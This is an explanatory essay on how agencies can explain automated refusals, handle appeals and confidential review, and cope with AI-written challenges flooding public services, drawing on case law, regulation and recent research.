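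| The facts form a very unusual combination | Someone invented the case | The applicant has an unusual life, or a record contains a mistake |

Even an accurate detector would mostly flag honest people, because probing is rare. If 200 of the agency's 100,000 applications were probes, a detector that caught 90 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the rest would flag 180 probes and 998 ordinary applications. About 85 per cent of its flags would therefore be wrong. Checking all 1,178 would also exceed the 1,000 reviews the agency can spare after handling its usual appeals.

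A flag can therefore justify checking the facts of an application, but not refusing to decide it or to hear an appeal. An applicant whose facts are true is entitled to a decision, even if a broker will also read it. If dozens of flagged files come from one broker, the agency can examine a sample and look into the broker's methods without delaying the clients' claims.

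## Choosing what reasons to give and when people may try again

A reason for a refusal can justify the agency's use of an automated system, show the applicant how to succeed next time, or give her grounds for overturning the decision. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, call these purposes justification, recourse and contestability, and argue that they need different information.

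Justification concerns the system as a whole: how often it is wrong, whether it works equally well for different groups, and whether it measures what matters under the law. Experts have to produce that evidence, and the agency can publish it once for everybody. If an audit found that 1,500 of the 10,000 refusals were wrong, a broker would learn nothing about the decision boundary from the published figure, and a refused applicant would learn very little about her own case.

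Recourse means treating the refusal as correct and looking for a fact that the applicant can change. A person who contests a decision suspects that it was wrong, and the facts that best show this are often ones she can't change. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, an employer's model would have hired Kenji if he had one more year of experience, or if he were white. He can use the first explanation to plan, but only the second gives him a reason to contest the decision. An employer who is allowed to choose which explanation to send will usually prefer the first.

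### Grounds for reversal that leave the boundary hidden

Counterfactual explanations can reveal a whole linear rule, but they are weak grounds for reversing a decision, as Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) show in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant and tells her that it would have accepted someone almost identical. If the two deserve the same treatment, one of those decisions is wrong, but the mistake may be the other person's acceptance, so the explanation doesn't show that she should have been accepted.

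They identify three better grounds for challenging a decision: the decider got a fact wrong, it overlooked evidence that would change the result, or equally good models give different results for the case.

An agency can help people find factual errors by showing them their records. This reveals which facts the system takes into account, but not how much weight it gives them. Huang and Grote describe a mortgage applicant, Aisha, whose bank has miscalculated her debt-to-income ratio. An explanation that mentions the ratio would alert her, but the bank might send one that mentions something else. They conclude that the bank should just ask her to confirm its record.

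The applicant supplies any overlooked evidence, so the agency only needs to tell her what it has already considered. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that considering more evidence does not, on average, increase a decider's mistakes, provided the decider weighs everything perfectly. A broker's client will send only what helps her, so a reviewer who receives one page of a bank statement should ask for the rest. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that their account suits cases where both sides want an accurate decision, and they leave open what to do in other cases.

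Disagreement between models is harder to disclose safely. Suppose the agency trains ten models on the same data by the same method, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random starting point, and all ten perform equally well. Three would accept an applicant and seven would refuse her. Whichever answer is right, a model picked at random has at least a 30 per cent chance of being wrong about her. Freiesleben and colleagues think she should be told this. But a split of three to seven often means that she is close to the boundary, and a broker could use the figure much like a score. The agency could instead keep the figure to itself and send the most divided refusals to a human reviewer without waiting for an appeal. It would have to pay for training and checking the extra models.

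Both papers also recommend letting people ask the system a limited number of "what if" questions. Huang and Grote accept that outsiders might use the answers to reconstruct the model, which is one reason for the limit. But a limit per person is a poor defence against a broker, who can pool many clients' questions. Those questions wouldn't need to match the clients' real circumstances.

Two narrower kinds of question would be safer. The agency could rerun a case with a corrected fact once the applicant has documented the correction. It could also test whether the result depends on a fact that she cannot change and the agency may not legally use, such as her ethnic origin. A gamer could do little with that answer except infer, if the result changed, that she was near the boundary. The agency should run these tests itself, because there may be many. Huang and Grote point out that a model might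 reject someone who would have succeeded as a white man, even though changing only race or only sex would have made no difference. Testing every combination of changes takes seven tests for three yes-or-no facts and 1,023 for ten.

### One refusal in four versions

Suppose a 71-year-old woman applies for the rent supplement, and the agency's model still counts bank accounts. She has two, but the system has recorded four because it added the accounts of another woman with the same name. She would have passed with the correct number. The agency could send her any of these letters.

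The first gives only the outcome:

> We have refused your application for the rent supplement. You may appeal within 60 days.

She can't identify any error from this. She may appeal because she believes she qualifies, but she won't know what to send. Someone trying to game the system learns only one yes-or-no answer.

The second lists the facts relied on:

> We have refused your application for the rent supplement. We used these facts: you are 71; your income is €1,240 a month (tax records); your rent is €640 a month (your lease); you have four bank accounts (bank register). We also scored the wording of your application. If a fact is wrong or something is missing, you can send us evidence. You may appeal within 60 days.

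She can see immediately that the number of accounts is wrong, and she could also see if the agency had overlooked a recent rent increase. But she couldn't tell whether the system had given a correct fact too much weight. Someone trying to game the system learns what the agency records and, more usefully, what it has failed to find. For example, someone with a fifth account abroad would discover that the agency doesn't know about it. The agency can reduce this risk by asking applicants to list all their accounts before it shows them its own record, so that anyone who hides one has already made a false statement.

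The third names the main criteria:

> We have refused your application for the rent supplement. The main reasons were the number of bank accounts in your name and your income. You may appeal within 60 days.

This letter is the best of the four for challenging a bad criterion, because she can ask what the number of accounts has to do with her need for help. She might also wonder why having two accounts counts against her, but she would have to guess that the agency had recorded four. Someone trying to game the system learns which facts are worth changing, but not by how much.

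The fourth describes the nearest acceptable case:

> We have refused your application for the rent supplement. We would have accepted it if your income had been €1,150 a month instead of €1,240. You may appeal within 60 days.

Her income really is €1,240, so she would probably conclude that the refusal was right. She would find the mistake only if the agency had happened to base its explanation on the number of accounts. Someone trying to game the system learns an exact point on the boundary between approval and refusal. The letter is useless as advice to an honest applicant, who could follow it only by reducing their income.

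The agency should normally combine the second and third letters. Suppose the combined letter prompts appeals from 300 of the 1,000 wrongly refused applicants who would otherwise not appeal, and shows 100 unqualified people how to get approved. If the reviewers can handle the extra appeals, the letter is worth sending when *w*, the relative harm of a wrongful refusal, exceeds one third. If adding the nearest acceptable case brings in 100 more good appeals but helps 500 more unqualified people, it is worth including only when *w* exceeds 5.

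Giving exact figures does no harm when the threshold is already public. An applicant for the wage top-up should learn that her payslips show fourteen hours and that the law requires sixteen. A broker learns nothing new from this, and the applicant can check both the count and the law.

### What the law requires

The main European ruling on such explanations is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025, case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment firm, had used an automated system to rate her a poor risk. When she asked for an explanation, the firm gave her information suggesting that her credit standing was very good.

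The court held that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people a right, on request, to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the decider actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and show them which of their data the system used. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step is enough. Another part of the same article lets people check whether their data are correct. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted the customer to receive the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores that the same formula had produced over about a year, a list that would be extremely useful to a broker.

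The court suggested that, for profiling of this kind, it could be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. That comes close to the fourth letter, but the court didn't require this method. An agency could therefore argue that the second and third letters together meet the standard, if they make clear how the facts led to the refusal. The first letter would not be an adequate answer to a request.

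A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides case by case how much the person may see. Austria could not keep its rule that trade secrets normally override the right of access. The judgment did not address gaming. An agency that wanted to withhold an explanation to prevent gaming would probably need legislation under Article 23 of the GDPR, which permits only necessary and proportionate restrictions.

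American credit law relies mainly on something like the third letter, called an adverse-action notice. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must give a refused applicant the specific, principal reasons or tell her how to get them. The reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. Telling her that she fell short of the qualifying score is not enough. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets no fixed number of reasons, but advises in its official interpretation that more than four are unlikely to help.

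The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) applied these rules to complex algorithms. If a model refused someone because of her profession, the lender probably could not give the reason as "insufficient projected income". If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where he shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague. The lender did not have to explain why a factor predicted repayment. The bureau withdrew this circular and an earlier one on algorithms on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*, but the withdrawal did not repeal the underlying duties. Amendments to Regulation B took effect on 21 July 2026. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley, lists three changes, none of which concerns these notices.

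An adverse-action notice won't necessarily reveal a recording error, but the Fair Credit Reporting Act can help a consumer find one. If a lender refuses her because of a credit report, she can get a free copy within 60 days and dispute any mistakes. The report shows her the data but not the lender's thresholds.

### When the law forbids an explanation

Banks must report transactions they suspect involve money laundering, and many countries forbid them to tell the customer. A customer who learned of a report could move the money or destroy records before investigators reached her. American law bars a bank from telling anyone involved in a transaction that the bank has reported it. In the United Kingdom, bank staff who disclose a report commit an offence if the disclosure is likely to prejudice an investigation, and they can be imprisoned for up to two years. The European Union has a similar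 ban.

These bans keep the existence of a report or investigation secret. They don't stop banks from explaining other account closures, but if a bank explained all of those, its silence would strongly hint to the remaining customers that they had been reported. Banks therefore have a reason to send uninformative letters to everyone. This can harm an innocent customer whom the bank has confused with someone of the same name. She can't correct a mistake she doesn't know about, so she needs somebody else to examine the evidence in confidence. A benefits agency that delays giving its reasons during a fraud investigation should set a date for reconsidering the delay, because the investigation no longer needs protection once it ends.

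### Waiting periods and changed facts

Someone who accepts the agency's reasons may want to apply again instead of appealing. A six-month waiting period would slow that person down, but not a broker who can learn from many clients' first applications. The waiting period mainly harms people whose circumstances change soon after a refusal, such as a tenant who loses her job the following week. It also harms wrongly refused applicants who find a new form less daunting than an appeal. If the supplement is worth €150 a month, a six-month wait costs each of them €900.

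The agency could instead accept a new application at any time if the applicant shows that a fact has changed. This stops people from resubmitting the same case in the hope of a different answer. It doesn't stop gaming, since someone could close a bank account to get a better score and show that as the change. It could also shut out an applicant whom the agency wrongly refused, because nothing about her has changed. She needs an appeal, or a rule that counts correcting a recorded fact as a change. People who can't easily get documents, such as those paid in cash, have the most trouble meeting the condition. The condition makes sense only if the refusal letter listed the facts the agency relied on, because otherwise applicants wouldn't know which facts they had to show were different.

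### One open case at a time

A limit of one open case prevents an applicant from having several appeals under way at once. At the earlier error rate of one in twenty, an applicant who filed ten groundless appeals a year would have about a 40 per cent chance of winning at least one. If each appeal takes six months and she must wait for the result before filing another, she can file only two a year, and her chance falls to about 10 per cent.

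The Social Security Administration, which pays federal disability benefits in the United States, has had such a limit since 2011. Under its ruling SSR 11-1p, a claimant generally cannot file a new disability claim for the same type of benefit while an earlier one is going through the agency's own appeals process. She has to either continue the appeal or start again, and starting again may cost her months of back payments. Disability insurance also depends on recent work, so a new claim based on a later illness may fail if her coverage has lapsed since the first claim.

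Continuing the appeal has its own risk. The Appeals Council, the last internal stage, generally considers new evidence only if it relates to the period before the judge's decision, so strong evidence that a claimant got worse after that date may not count. If the council rejects the evidence for that reason and she makes a new disability insurance claim within six months, the agency treats the date she requested the council's review as her filing date. This helps only people who understand the notice and act in time. The longer appeals take, the more the limit on new evidence hurts claimants whose health is deteriorating.

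### Generous retries in the patent system

American patent law is far more permissive. An inventor whose application is still pending can file a continuation, a further application that uses the same description of the invention but may claim different legal rights over it. Each continuation keeps the original filing date, and the law doesn't limit how many an inventor can file. An inventor who described her idea well but worded her claims badly can therefore correct the wording without losing priority to a competitor who filed in the meantime.

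Companies with money for lawyers can get much more out of the same freedom. They can accept a narrow patent now and keep arguing for a broader one, or watch what competitors sell and write new claims that cover it. In 1988 the Federal Circuit, the American appeals court for patents, held that writing claims to cover a competitor's product is not improper. Competitors therefore can't be sure what a pending application will eventually cover, and other applicants wait longer because of the extra filings.

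In 2007 the Patent and Trademark Office tried to limit inventors to two continuations and one request for continued examination, unless they could explain why they needed more. Opponents sued, a court blocked the rules before they took effect, and the office abandoned them in 2009. Time spent on continuations still shortens protection, because patents on applications filed since June 1995 normally expire 20 years after the earliest filing date claimed. An inventor who spends eight years on continuations has at most twelve years of protection left from the last one.

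Reapplying is more valuable when applicants keep their original application date, and a benefits agency can decide who keeps it. If a new application corrects the record of something that was already true when the applicant first applied, the agency should pay from the original date. If the applicant's circumstances changed later, it should pay from the date of the change. The pensioner with two bank accounts would recover everything she had missed. Someone who closed two of her four accounts to improve her score would get nothing for the earlier months, though she might still qualify from then on if the agency kept counting accounts.

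The agency could combine this with a limit of one open case for each benefit, and let applicants add new facts to that case so they don't have to choose between an appeal and a new claim. A three-month wait would apply only to people who reapply without a correction or a change in their circumstances. These rules would still be hard on applicants with irregular earnings, because their earnings change every month and they would have to document each change. For them, the agency should check the tax records itself before asking for more documents.

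## Using ombudsmen, auditors and advocates when reasons must stay confidential

A benefits agency sometimes has a good reason to keep part of a case confidential. Suppose an informant says that a pensioner on the rent supplement is secretly letting out a flat, and the agency stops her payments. A full explanation could expose the informant, but with no explanation the pensioner can't answer the allegation, even if she sold the flat two years ago. The usual compromise is confidential review, in which a trusted third party sees the entire rule and case file, and the person affected by the decision receives the reviewer's finding.

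### Setting up a confidential review

The legislature first has to decide who appoints and pays the reviewer. If the agency renews her contract every year, she may expect to lose the work if she rules against the agency too often. A single long appointment, paid from a budget the agency doesn't control, removes that worry.

The reviewer needs access to the rule as it stood on the day of the decision, the applicant's data, and the staff's notes and messages. She should be able to search for these herself, because otherwise she can only check the agency's account against documents the agency chose.

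What the reviewer may tell the applicant matters just as much. A pensioner can't answer an allegation if she hears only that the reviewer found "no error". If she is told "We believe you have received rent from a flat in Harbour Street since March", she can send in the contract showing that the flat was sold, and she still doesn't learn the informant's name or the weight of any criterion.

Finally, the finding has to have some effect. A reviewer may be able to order a new decision or only recommend a remedy. A court can go further and stop the agency from relying on evidence it refuses to disclose.

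### An ombudsman who can read everything

The UK's Parliamentary Ombudsman, who investigates complaints of maladministration by government departments, has wide access to evidence but little power to compel departments to act. Under the Parliamentary Commissioner Act 1967, the Crown appoints the ombudsman and Parliament funds the office. The ombudsman can demand documents and testimony as a court can, and departments cannot refuse on grounds of official secrecy, although Cabinet papers are exempt. Investigations are held in private. A minister can also forbid the ombudsman to disclose particular information if doing so would harm the public interest, so the ombudsman may be unable to describe the document that decided a case, even after reading it.

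An ombudsman's investigation would help the earlier applicant whose record included another woman's bank accounts. An investigator with the file could spot the mix-up without revealing how much an account counts toward the decision. But the ombudsman cannot overrule a discretionary decision just because it was harsh, and normally cannot take a case that the person could reasonably have brought to a tribunal.

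The ombudsman also cannot order a department to pay. In March 2024 the ombudsman recommended compensation for women whom the government had told too late about a rise in their state pension age, and in December 2024 the government declined to pay it. The 1967 Act lets the ombudsman report an unremedied injustice to Parliament, but reporting works only if enough members care about the injustice.

### Lawyers who see what their clients cannot

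British courts can use a closed material procedure to consider evidence that one party may not see because disclosure would harm national security or another important public interest. A special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance, represents the excluded party in the closed part of the case but doesn't take instructions from them.

Chamberlain's judgment in *Al-Libi v Home Office & others* (2026) describes how the government tried to make these advocates trustworthy. The Law Officers, the government's chief legal advisers, appoint them. In the early 2000s they also advised the ministers who detained terrorism suspects, and some detainees refused to have anything to do with the system. After a parliamentary inquiry in 2005, the government agreed to let excluded people choose an advocate from a list of cleared lawyers. In 2006 it added a support office to handle the secret papers. The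 office is meant to act independently, but its staff work for the Government Legal Department, which also defends the government in these cases.

An advocate can talk freely with the excluded person until she receives the secret material. After that, she needs the court's permission. She can still argue for more disclosure, point out contradictions and suggest innocent explanations, but she can't offer an alibi she doesn't know about.

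Advocates sometimes win without any help from the person they represent. Simon (2025), in *Divisional Court publishes closed judgment in successful challenge against exclusion*, reports on an Afghan judge and a journalist whose names were in a leaked British government dataset. The government had left them out of the relocation scheme it set up after the leak. Special advocates successfully challenged their exclusion in April 2024, when neither claimant knew there was a decision to challenge.

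### The duty to disclose the gist

In *AF (No 3)*, the House of Lords decided how much an excluded person must be told. The case concerned three men under control orders, which severely restricted the movements of people reasonably suspected of involvement in terrorism. The judge at AF's hearing had found that the essence of the case against AF was in the closed material, and that AF did not know what it was.

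Phillips, Hoffmann and colleagues held in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF* (2009) that each man challenging his control order had to receive enough information about the allegations to give his advocate effective instructions. This minimum, often called the gist, need not include the sources or details of the evidence. An allegation that someone attended a terrorist training camp at a stated place between stated dates would be specific enough, because he could answer that he was somewhere else. If he hears only general assertions, and the decision rests solely or decisively on closed material, the hearing is unfair however strong that material is. If the government still chooses to keep the information secret, the court can bar it from relying on the evidence, and the order may fail.

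The government had wanted an exception for cases in which disclosure could not change the result. Lord Phillips thought that experienced judges, helped by special advocates, could have applied it with little risk of injustice, but he accepted the case for a firm rule. A judge who hears only one side may not be able to tell an overwhelming case from a misunderstanding that the suspect could clear up. People also resent unexplained penalties, and the public must be able to see that a court is doing justice.

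Lord Hoffmann agreed with the outcome only because the European Court of Human Rights had decided the point a few months earlier, and he thought that court was wrong. In his experience, evidence that a good tribunal finds irrefutable is rarely refuted, and he thought a rigid rule would let dangerous people escape control. His argument depends on mistakes being rare and the danger being great, but at the example agency wrongful refusals are common and a mistaken award usually costs only money.

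The duty to give the gist does not cover every closed case. In *Tariq v Home Office* (2011), an employment dispute, the Supreme Court did not insist on it. In *C3, R (on the application of) v Secretary of State*, Jay (2026) considers whether it extends to C3, a British woman in a Syrian camp who wants consular help to come home. A court must decide whether the European right to a fair hearing applies to the dispute and, if so, how much disclosure the stakes require. Jay contrasts consular help, which is discretionary, with state benefits that people are entitled to if they meet the conditions, so a benefits claimant has a stronger claim to that right than C3. But losing a rent supplement is far less severe than a control order, so a court might accept less disclosure. The agency would do better to give the gist in every case, since that takes little effort and may prevent a wrongful refusal.

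### When the government opened an advocate's safe

A reviewer can lose her independence through everyday arrangements such as who collects her papers. Abu Faraj al-Libi, a prisoner at Guantanamo Bay, is suing the British government, alleging that its intelligence services were complicit in his torture. One of his special advocates, Rachel Toney, had acted in a similar claim by another prisoner, Abu Zubaydah, which was settled in July 2025. She twice asked for someone to collect the secret files from that case, but nobody did. She used the files to argue for wider disclosure in al-Libi's case, and in December 2025 the judge ruled in her favour.

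Lawyers at the Secret Intelligence Service, the foreign intelligence agency, pressed for the files. On 20 January 2026 a government security officer emailed Toney to say that staff would collect them that afternoon. She replied 23 minutes later, asking for another day and refusing to give up her own notes, but the officer had already left. Three officials opened her safe in her absence, took the files and deleted a folder from her secure laptop. One of the officials belonged to the legal team defending the government against al-Libi.

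Chamberlain did not find that the intelligence officers had an improper purpose. They believed Toney was using the papers in a way that broke the rules, and there were genuine security reasons to object. The entry was lawful because staff at her chambers let the officials in. No government lawyer read the papers, and the government returned them after a hearing in February. But Toney had done nothing wrong, and intelligence lawyers had discussed reporting her to her vetting officer, her professional regulator or the Attorney General. Chamberlain concluded that, at a minimum, only the support office should collect such material in future, and that the office should have resisted the demand much more firmly.

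An advocate who wins a ruling and then learns that her opponents have discussed her clearance has a reason to be more cautious next time. An early sign of capture is therefore that the decider controls something the reviewer needs, such as her clearance, her staff or access to her files. Rarely finding against the decider is a more ambiguous sign, because the decider may usually be right.

### Too few people to do the work

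Few lawyers do this job. UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2021) introduced a joint submission by 33 special advocates, who between them had worked on every case under the Justice and Security Act 2013, the law that extended closed procedures to civil claims generally. In April 2024, 25 advocates, including 16 King's Counsel (senior barristers), told the Attorney General that they would accept no new appointments until the government fixed the system's defects. In UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2024), one of the longest-serving advocates complains of inadequate support and notes that the pay scale had not changed since 2001. This advocate was a party to the dispute, but an official review had also called for urgent action on resources. The government continued to recruit, and Temple Garden Chambers' *Emilie Pottle appointed as a Special Advocate by the Attorney-General* (2025)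 announced a new appointment in April 2025.

This shortage arose with a very small caseload. The Ministry of Justice's *Report on the use of closed material procedure* (2026) counts 13 applications to use the procedure under the 2013 Act in the year to June 2025. Other laws have their own closed procedures, so the advocates' total work was greater. But if only 5 per cent of the example agency's 2,000 appeals involved confidential evidence, it would have 100 such cases, nearly eight times the number of applications under the Act. It could not give each applicant a personal advocate, so it would have to use ordinary reviewers with access to the file and keep advocates for cases in which someone stands to lose a great deal.

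Closed judgments also make it hard to learn from earlier cases. Almost every listed advocate complained in a July 2024 letter to the Attorney General that there was still no database of these judgments (UK Human Rights Blog, 2024). Without one, an advocate may never discover that a judge has already rejected the argument the government is making.

### When the reviewers are misled

Having several reviewers offers little protection if they all depend on the same account. In 2022 the Attorney General asked the High Court to stop the BBC from identifying a man known as X, an MI5 agent accused of abusing two women. A senior officer at MI5, the domestic security service, testified that it had neither confirmed nor denied to the BBC's reporter, Daniel De Simone, that X was an agent. When the special advocates made enquiries, MI5 repeated the claim and added detail.

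MI5's evidence was false, because its head of communications had told De Simone in June 2020 that X was an agent. Carr, Sharp and Chamberlain (2025), in *HM Attorney General for England and Wales v BBC*, found that the evidence had misled the High Court, the special advocates, the tribunal that hears complaints about the intelligence services, and the commissioner who oversees their surveillance. MI5 apologised and, after investigating, blamed a series of mistakes rather than any intention to deceive. The judges found MI5's investigations too deficient to rely on and called for another.

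The truth came out only because De Simone had kept notes and recordings of conversations at which none of the official reviewers had been present. The subject of a decision often has similar first-hand knowledge that reviewers lack, which is another reason to tell them the gist of the reasons. A pensioner who is told that she let out a flat in March can check that against her own papers, while a reviewer who sees only the agency's file may find it consistent.

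### Researchers who inspect online platforms

Courts and ombudsmen look at one person's case, but researchers can study many cases at once with data they request under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act. The article covers the largest online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the European Union. A researcher applies to a national regulator, which checks that she belongs to a research organisation, has no commercial interest in the work, discloses her funding and can keep the data secure. The regulator in the platform's home country then sends the platform a formal request. The platform has 15 days to object that it doesn't have the data, or that access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. If it objects, it must propose an alternative.

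The research must concern risks to society as a whole, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to fundamental rights, or the platform's measures against those risks. Researchers must publish their results free of charge. When a platform removes a user's post, the user gets no finding about that post from the research, and researchers cannot order the platform to change anything. But the European Commission can investigate what researchers report and fine a platform up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

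The vetting procedure became available on 29 October 2025. As of October 2026, it is too early to judge how much researchers will uncover through it, because each project has to go through vetting, a request, possible objections and the analysis itself before anyone can read the results. Platforms have a separate, older duty to let researchers use data that is already public. The Commission fined X, the social network, €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing that access.

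The same law also requires these platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor's fee must not depend on the result, and a firm cannot audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The platform still chooses its auditor, which gives audit firms a commercial reason to be lenient. Vetted researchers don't rely on the platform for fees, but they may need it to explain what the data mean.

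### Vetting users of restricted AI systems

Some AI developers vet people for a different purpose. Their systems refuse certain requests because an attacker could misuse the answers, but these refusals also block professionals who need them for legitimate work. In February 2026, OpenAI announced Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that lets security professionals use its models for defensive work with fewer restrictions. Individuals can verify their identity, and companies can apply on behalf of their teams.

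Relaxing restrictions for people it has checked spares the developer from explaining exactly where those restrictions lie. But the developer sets the conditions and decides who meets them, so this is not confidential review by a third party. An honest researcher who fails the check, perhaps because she has no employer to vouch for her, is in much the same position as a refused benefits applicant. An outside reviewer with access to the criteria and her application could look for a mistake without publishing the criteria.

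### Proving that a secret rule was applied

Cryptography can replace some of the trust these arrangements require. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) proposed that a decision-maker commit to a rule in advance and later prove that it applied that rule, without showing the rule to anyone.

The agency first writes down its rule *R* and picks a long random number *r*. It puts both through a hash function *H*, a public procedure that turns any text into a short fingerprint, and publishes the result:

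*c* = *H*(*R*, *r*)

Nobody can work back from *c* to the rule, and the agency can't find a different rule that gives the same *c*. Without the random number, if the only secret were a pass mark from 1 to 1,000, an outsider could compute all 1,000 fingerprints and see which one matched.

When the agency refuses an applicant, it supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, you could convince a colour-blind friend that two otherwise identical balls have different colours without telling him which is red. He holds them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, then shows them to you again, and you say whether he swapped them. If you were guessing, the chance of being right 20 times running would be about one in a million. The agency's proof shows mathematically that the agency knows an *R* and an *r* that produce the published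 *c*, and that this same *R* gives a refusal when applied to the applicant's recorded facts.

Such a proof would catch an official who used a harsher rule for one applicant, or an agency that changed its rule after the event. It wouldn't show that the rule is fair, lawful or sensible. An agency could prove that it had followed its rule even if the rule refused everyone from a poor district. It could also prove a narrower claim, such as that the rule never uses ethnic origin, but the rule might use postcode as a proxy, and someone would have to know enough about the rule to ask. The proof also doesn't show that the facts are true. The woman whose record showed four bank accounts instead of two would receive a valid proof that the rule refuses people with four. Brokers could still pool their clients' results to work out the rule, because the proof doesn't hide the decisions.

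Commitments are therefore most useful alongside a human reviewer. An ombudsman can ask the agency for *R* and *r*, compute the fingerprint herself and compare it with the published one. If they match, she knows that the agency committed to this rule before it decided the case and didn't rewrite it for her review.

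## Planning review capacity for machine-written challenges

Reviewers can read only a limited number of files a year, and AI now lets people write appeals much faster than anyone can read them. A chatbot can turn a refusal letter into pages of legal argument within a minute. This helps applicants who struggle with official language, but it also gives the same number of reviewers more work.

### Evidence from 84 public services

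In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) looked for government services that AI agents are already flooding with requests, counting ordinary chatbots that can search the web as agents. With the help of language models, they screened 2,288 services in 12 countries. They kept a case only if AI could plausibly have made requests easier, demand had changed, and an official or a reputable outside source blamed the change on AI. That left 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions. Officials blamed AI in 58 of them, and only outside sources did so in the other 26.

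Requests became more complex, usually longer, in 76 of the cases and more numerous in 50. Both changes occurred in 42. In 87 per cent of cases, the chatbot made it easy to produce legal-sounding text, and people generally handled the rest of the process themselves. Schmitz and colleagues found no sign yet of AI agents flooding services by using government websites on their own. Some German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, largely blame AI for a 55 per cent rise in their caseload in 2025, and some of the letters they received were more than 4,000 pages long.

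Most cases involve people acting in good faith. The exceptions include Brazilians who applied for disability benefits with AI-generated medical certificates, and a few organised campaigns, such as mass challenges to voter registrations in the United States.

Schmitz and colleagues state that their data cannot show how common flooding is or how much of it AI causes. They collected only positive cases, so 84 out of 2,288 is not a rate. Only 25 cases included yearly volume figures, and some of the rises began before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Long text may also be overrepresented, because officials can recognise a chatbot's prose but not a short online form that an agent has filled in. Schmitz and colleagues respond that so many different bodies are unlikely to have made the same mistake independently. But the officials may not be independent, since they follow the same news, and blaming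 chatbots is more comfortable than admitting that a service is understaffed or makes too many errors.

### Which services are most exposed

The paper also includes a risk matrix of 13 factors. Flooding is more likely when capable agents are widely available, when they can easily use the service's website, when applying used to take a lot of effort, and when success is worth a lot of money. It does more damage when the service has little spare capacity, when the law requires staff to process every request, when the budget assumes that many entitled people won't claim, and when each success leads to further costs. Schmitz and colleagues expect the greatest near-term risk in services that are financially attractive but complicated to use, such as courts and tax offices.

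The example agency's appeals channel fits that description. An appeal is free and can win a monthly payment. The staff could absorb only 1,000 extra appeals, and 8,000 refused applicants don't currently appeal. Unlike a complaints office open to everyone, though, the agency can't receive more than 10,000 appeals, because each refusal can be appealed only once.

An agency should use the matrix as a checklist. Schmitz and colleagues did not place their own cases in it, and nobody has yet tested whether its factors predict flooding.

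### Complaints in the United Kingdom

The Legal Ombudsman, which handles complaints about lawyers in England and Wales, received 14,259 new complaints in the year to March 2026, up 3,812 from 10,447 the year before. It accepted 1,209 more complaints for resolution than in the previous year, but resolved 71 fewer. Its news release *Rising demand highlights opportunities to improve legal services* gives the total of new complaints as 14,529, but two digits were probably swapped, because the release reports a 37 per cent increase, which fits 14,259, and 14,529 would be a 39 per cent increase.

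Research on how people use AI to complain, released by the ombudsman in October 2026, found signs of AI use in 51 per cent of the complaint files reviewed (Rose, 2026, in *LeO*). These signs included heavy use of bold text and unsubstantiated references to rules. The true share may be higher or lower, because a careful user would remove both signs and a person could produce either without AI.

The research also included a survey of 2,196 adults. Of the 22 per cent who had made or considered a formal complaint about a regulated service in the past year, 54 per cent had used AI to help. Among those who used it to decide whether to complain, 47 per cent said it influenced them not to, and 32 per cent said it influenced them to go ahead. These two figures come from about 260 people at most, and the survey doesn't show whether the people who gave up had good cases. A chatbot that wrongly tells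 a refused applicant that the agency was right would shorten the queue by leaving an error uncorrected.

Other bodies report similar pressure. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms, expects 228,600 new complaints in 2026–27, 15 per cent more than it budgeted for, according to LBC's *Cost of living and AI behind rising complaints, says financial ombudsman*. Up to a third of a sample of its recent complaints appeared to be largely written by AI, according to Which?'s *Bank complaint delays warning as AI 'makes up fake laws'*. Government bodies received 94,526 freedom of information requests in 2025, up from 83,041 in 2024, Civil Service World's *ICO publishes guidance to help public bodies handle AI-generated FOI requests* reports. For the courts, Schmitz and colleagues list Britain's online service for money claims among their cases.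 In May 2026 the senior judge Lord Briggs predicted a "tsunami" of small and medium-sized claims from people using AI without a lawyer, according to Mondaq's *AI Led Complaints In The Disciplinary Context*.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates information rights in the UK, issued guidance on AI-written requests in May 2026. Its *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says a public body must answer such a request if it meets the ordinary legal requirements, even if it misstates the law or cites cases that don't exist. The ICO's *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI-generated FOI requests* says none of this changes the law. The ICO took the same approach to requests for copies of personal data in November 2026. The National Law Review's *New ICO Guidance on AI-Assisted SARs* says an organisation can take longer over a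 complex request, but should not treat one as complex solely because it is long or because AI helped to write it.

### What else could explain the rises

Complaints about buying and selling homes made up 886 of the 1,209 additional complaints the Legal Ombudsman accepted, and the ombudsman links them to delays, poor communication and problems with registration. If chatbots alone were responsible, the rise would probably be spread more evenly across types of legal work. A quarter of all complainants said that their lawyer had never sent a final response to their original complaint, which left them little choice but to go to the ombudsman.

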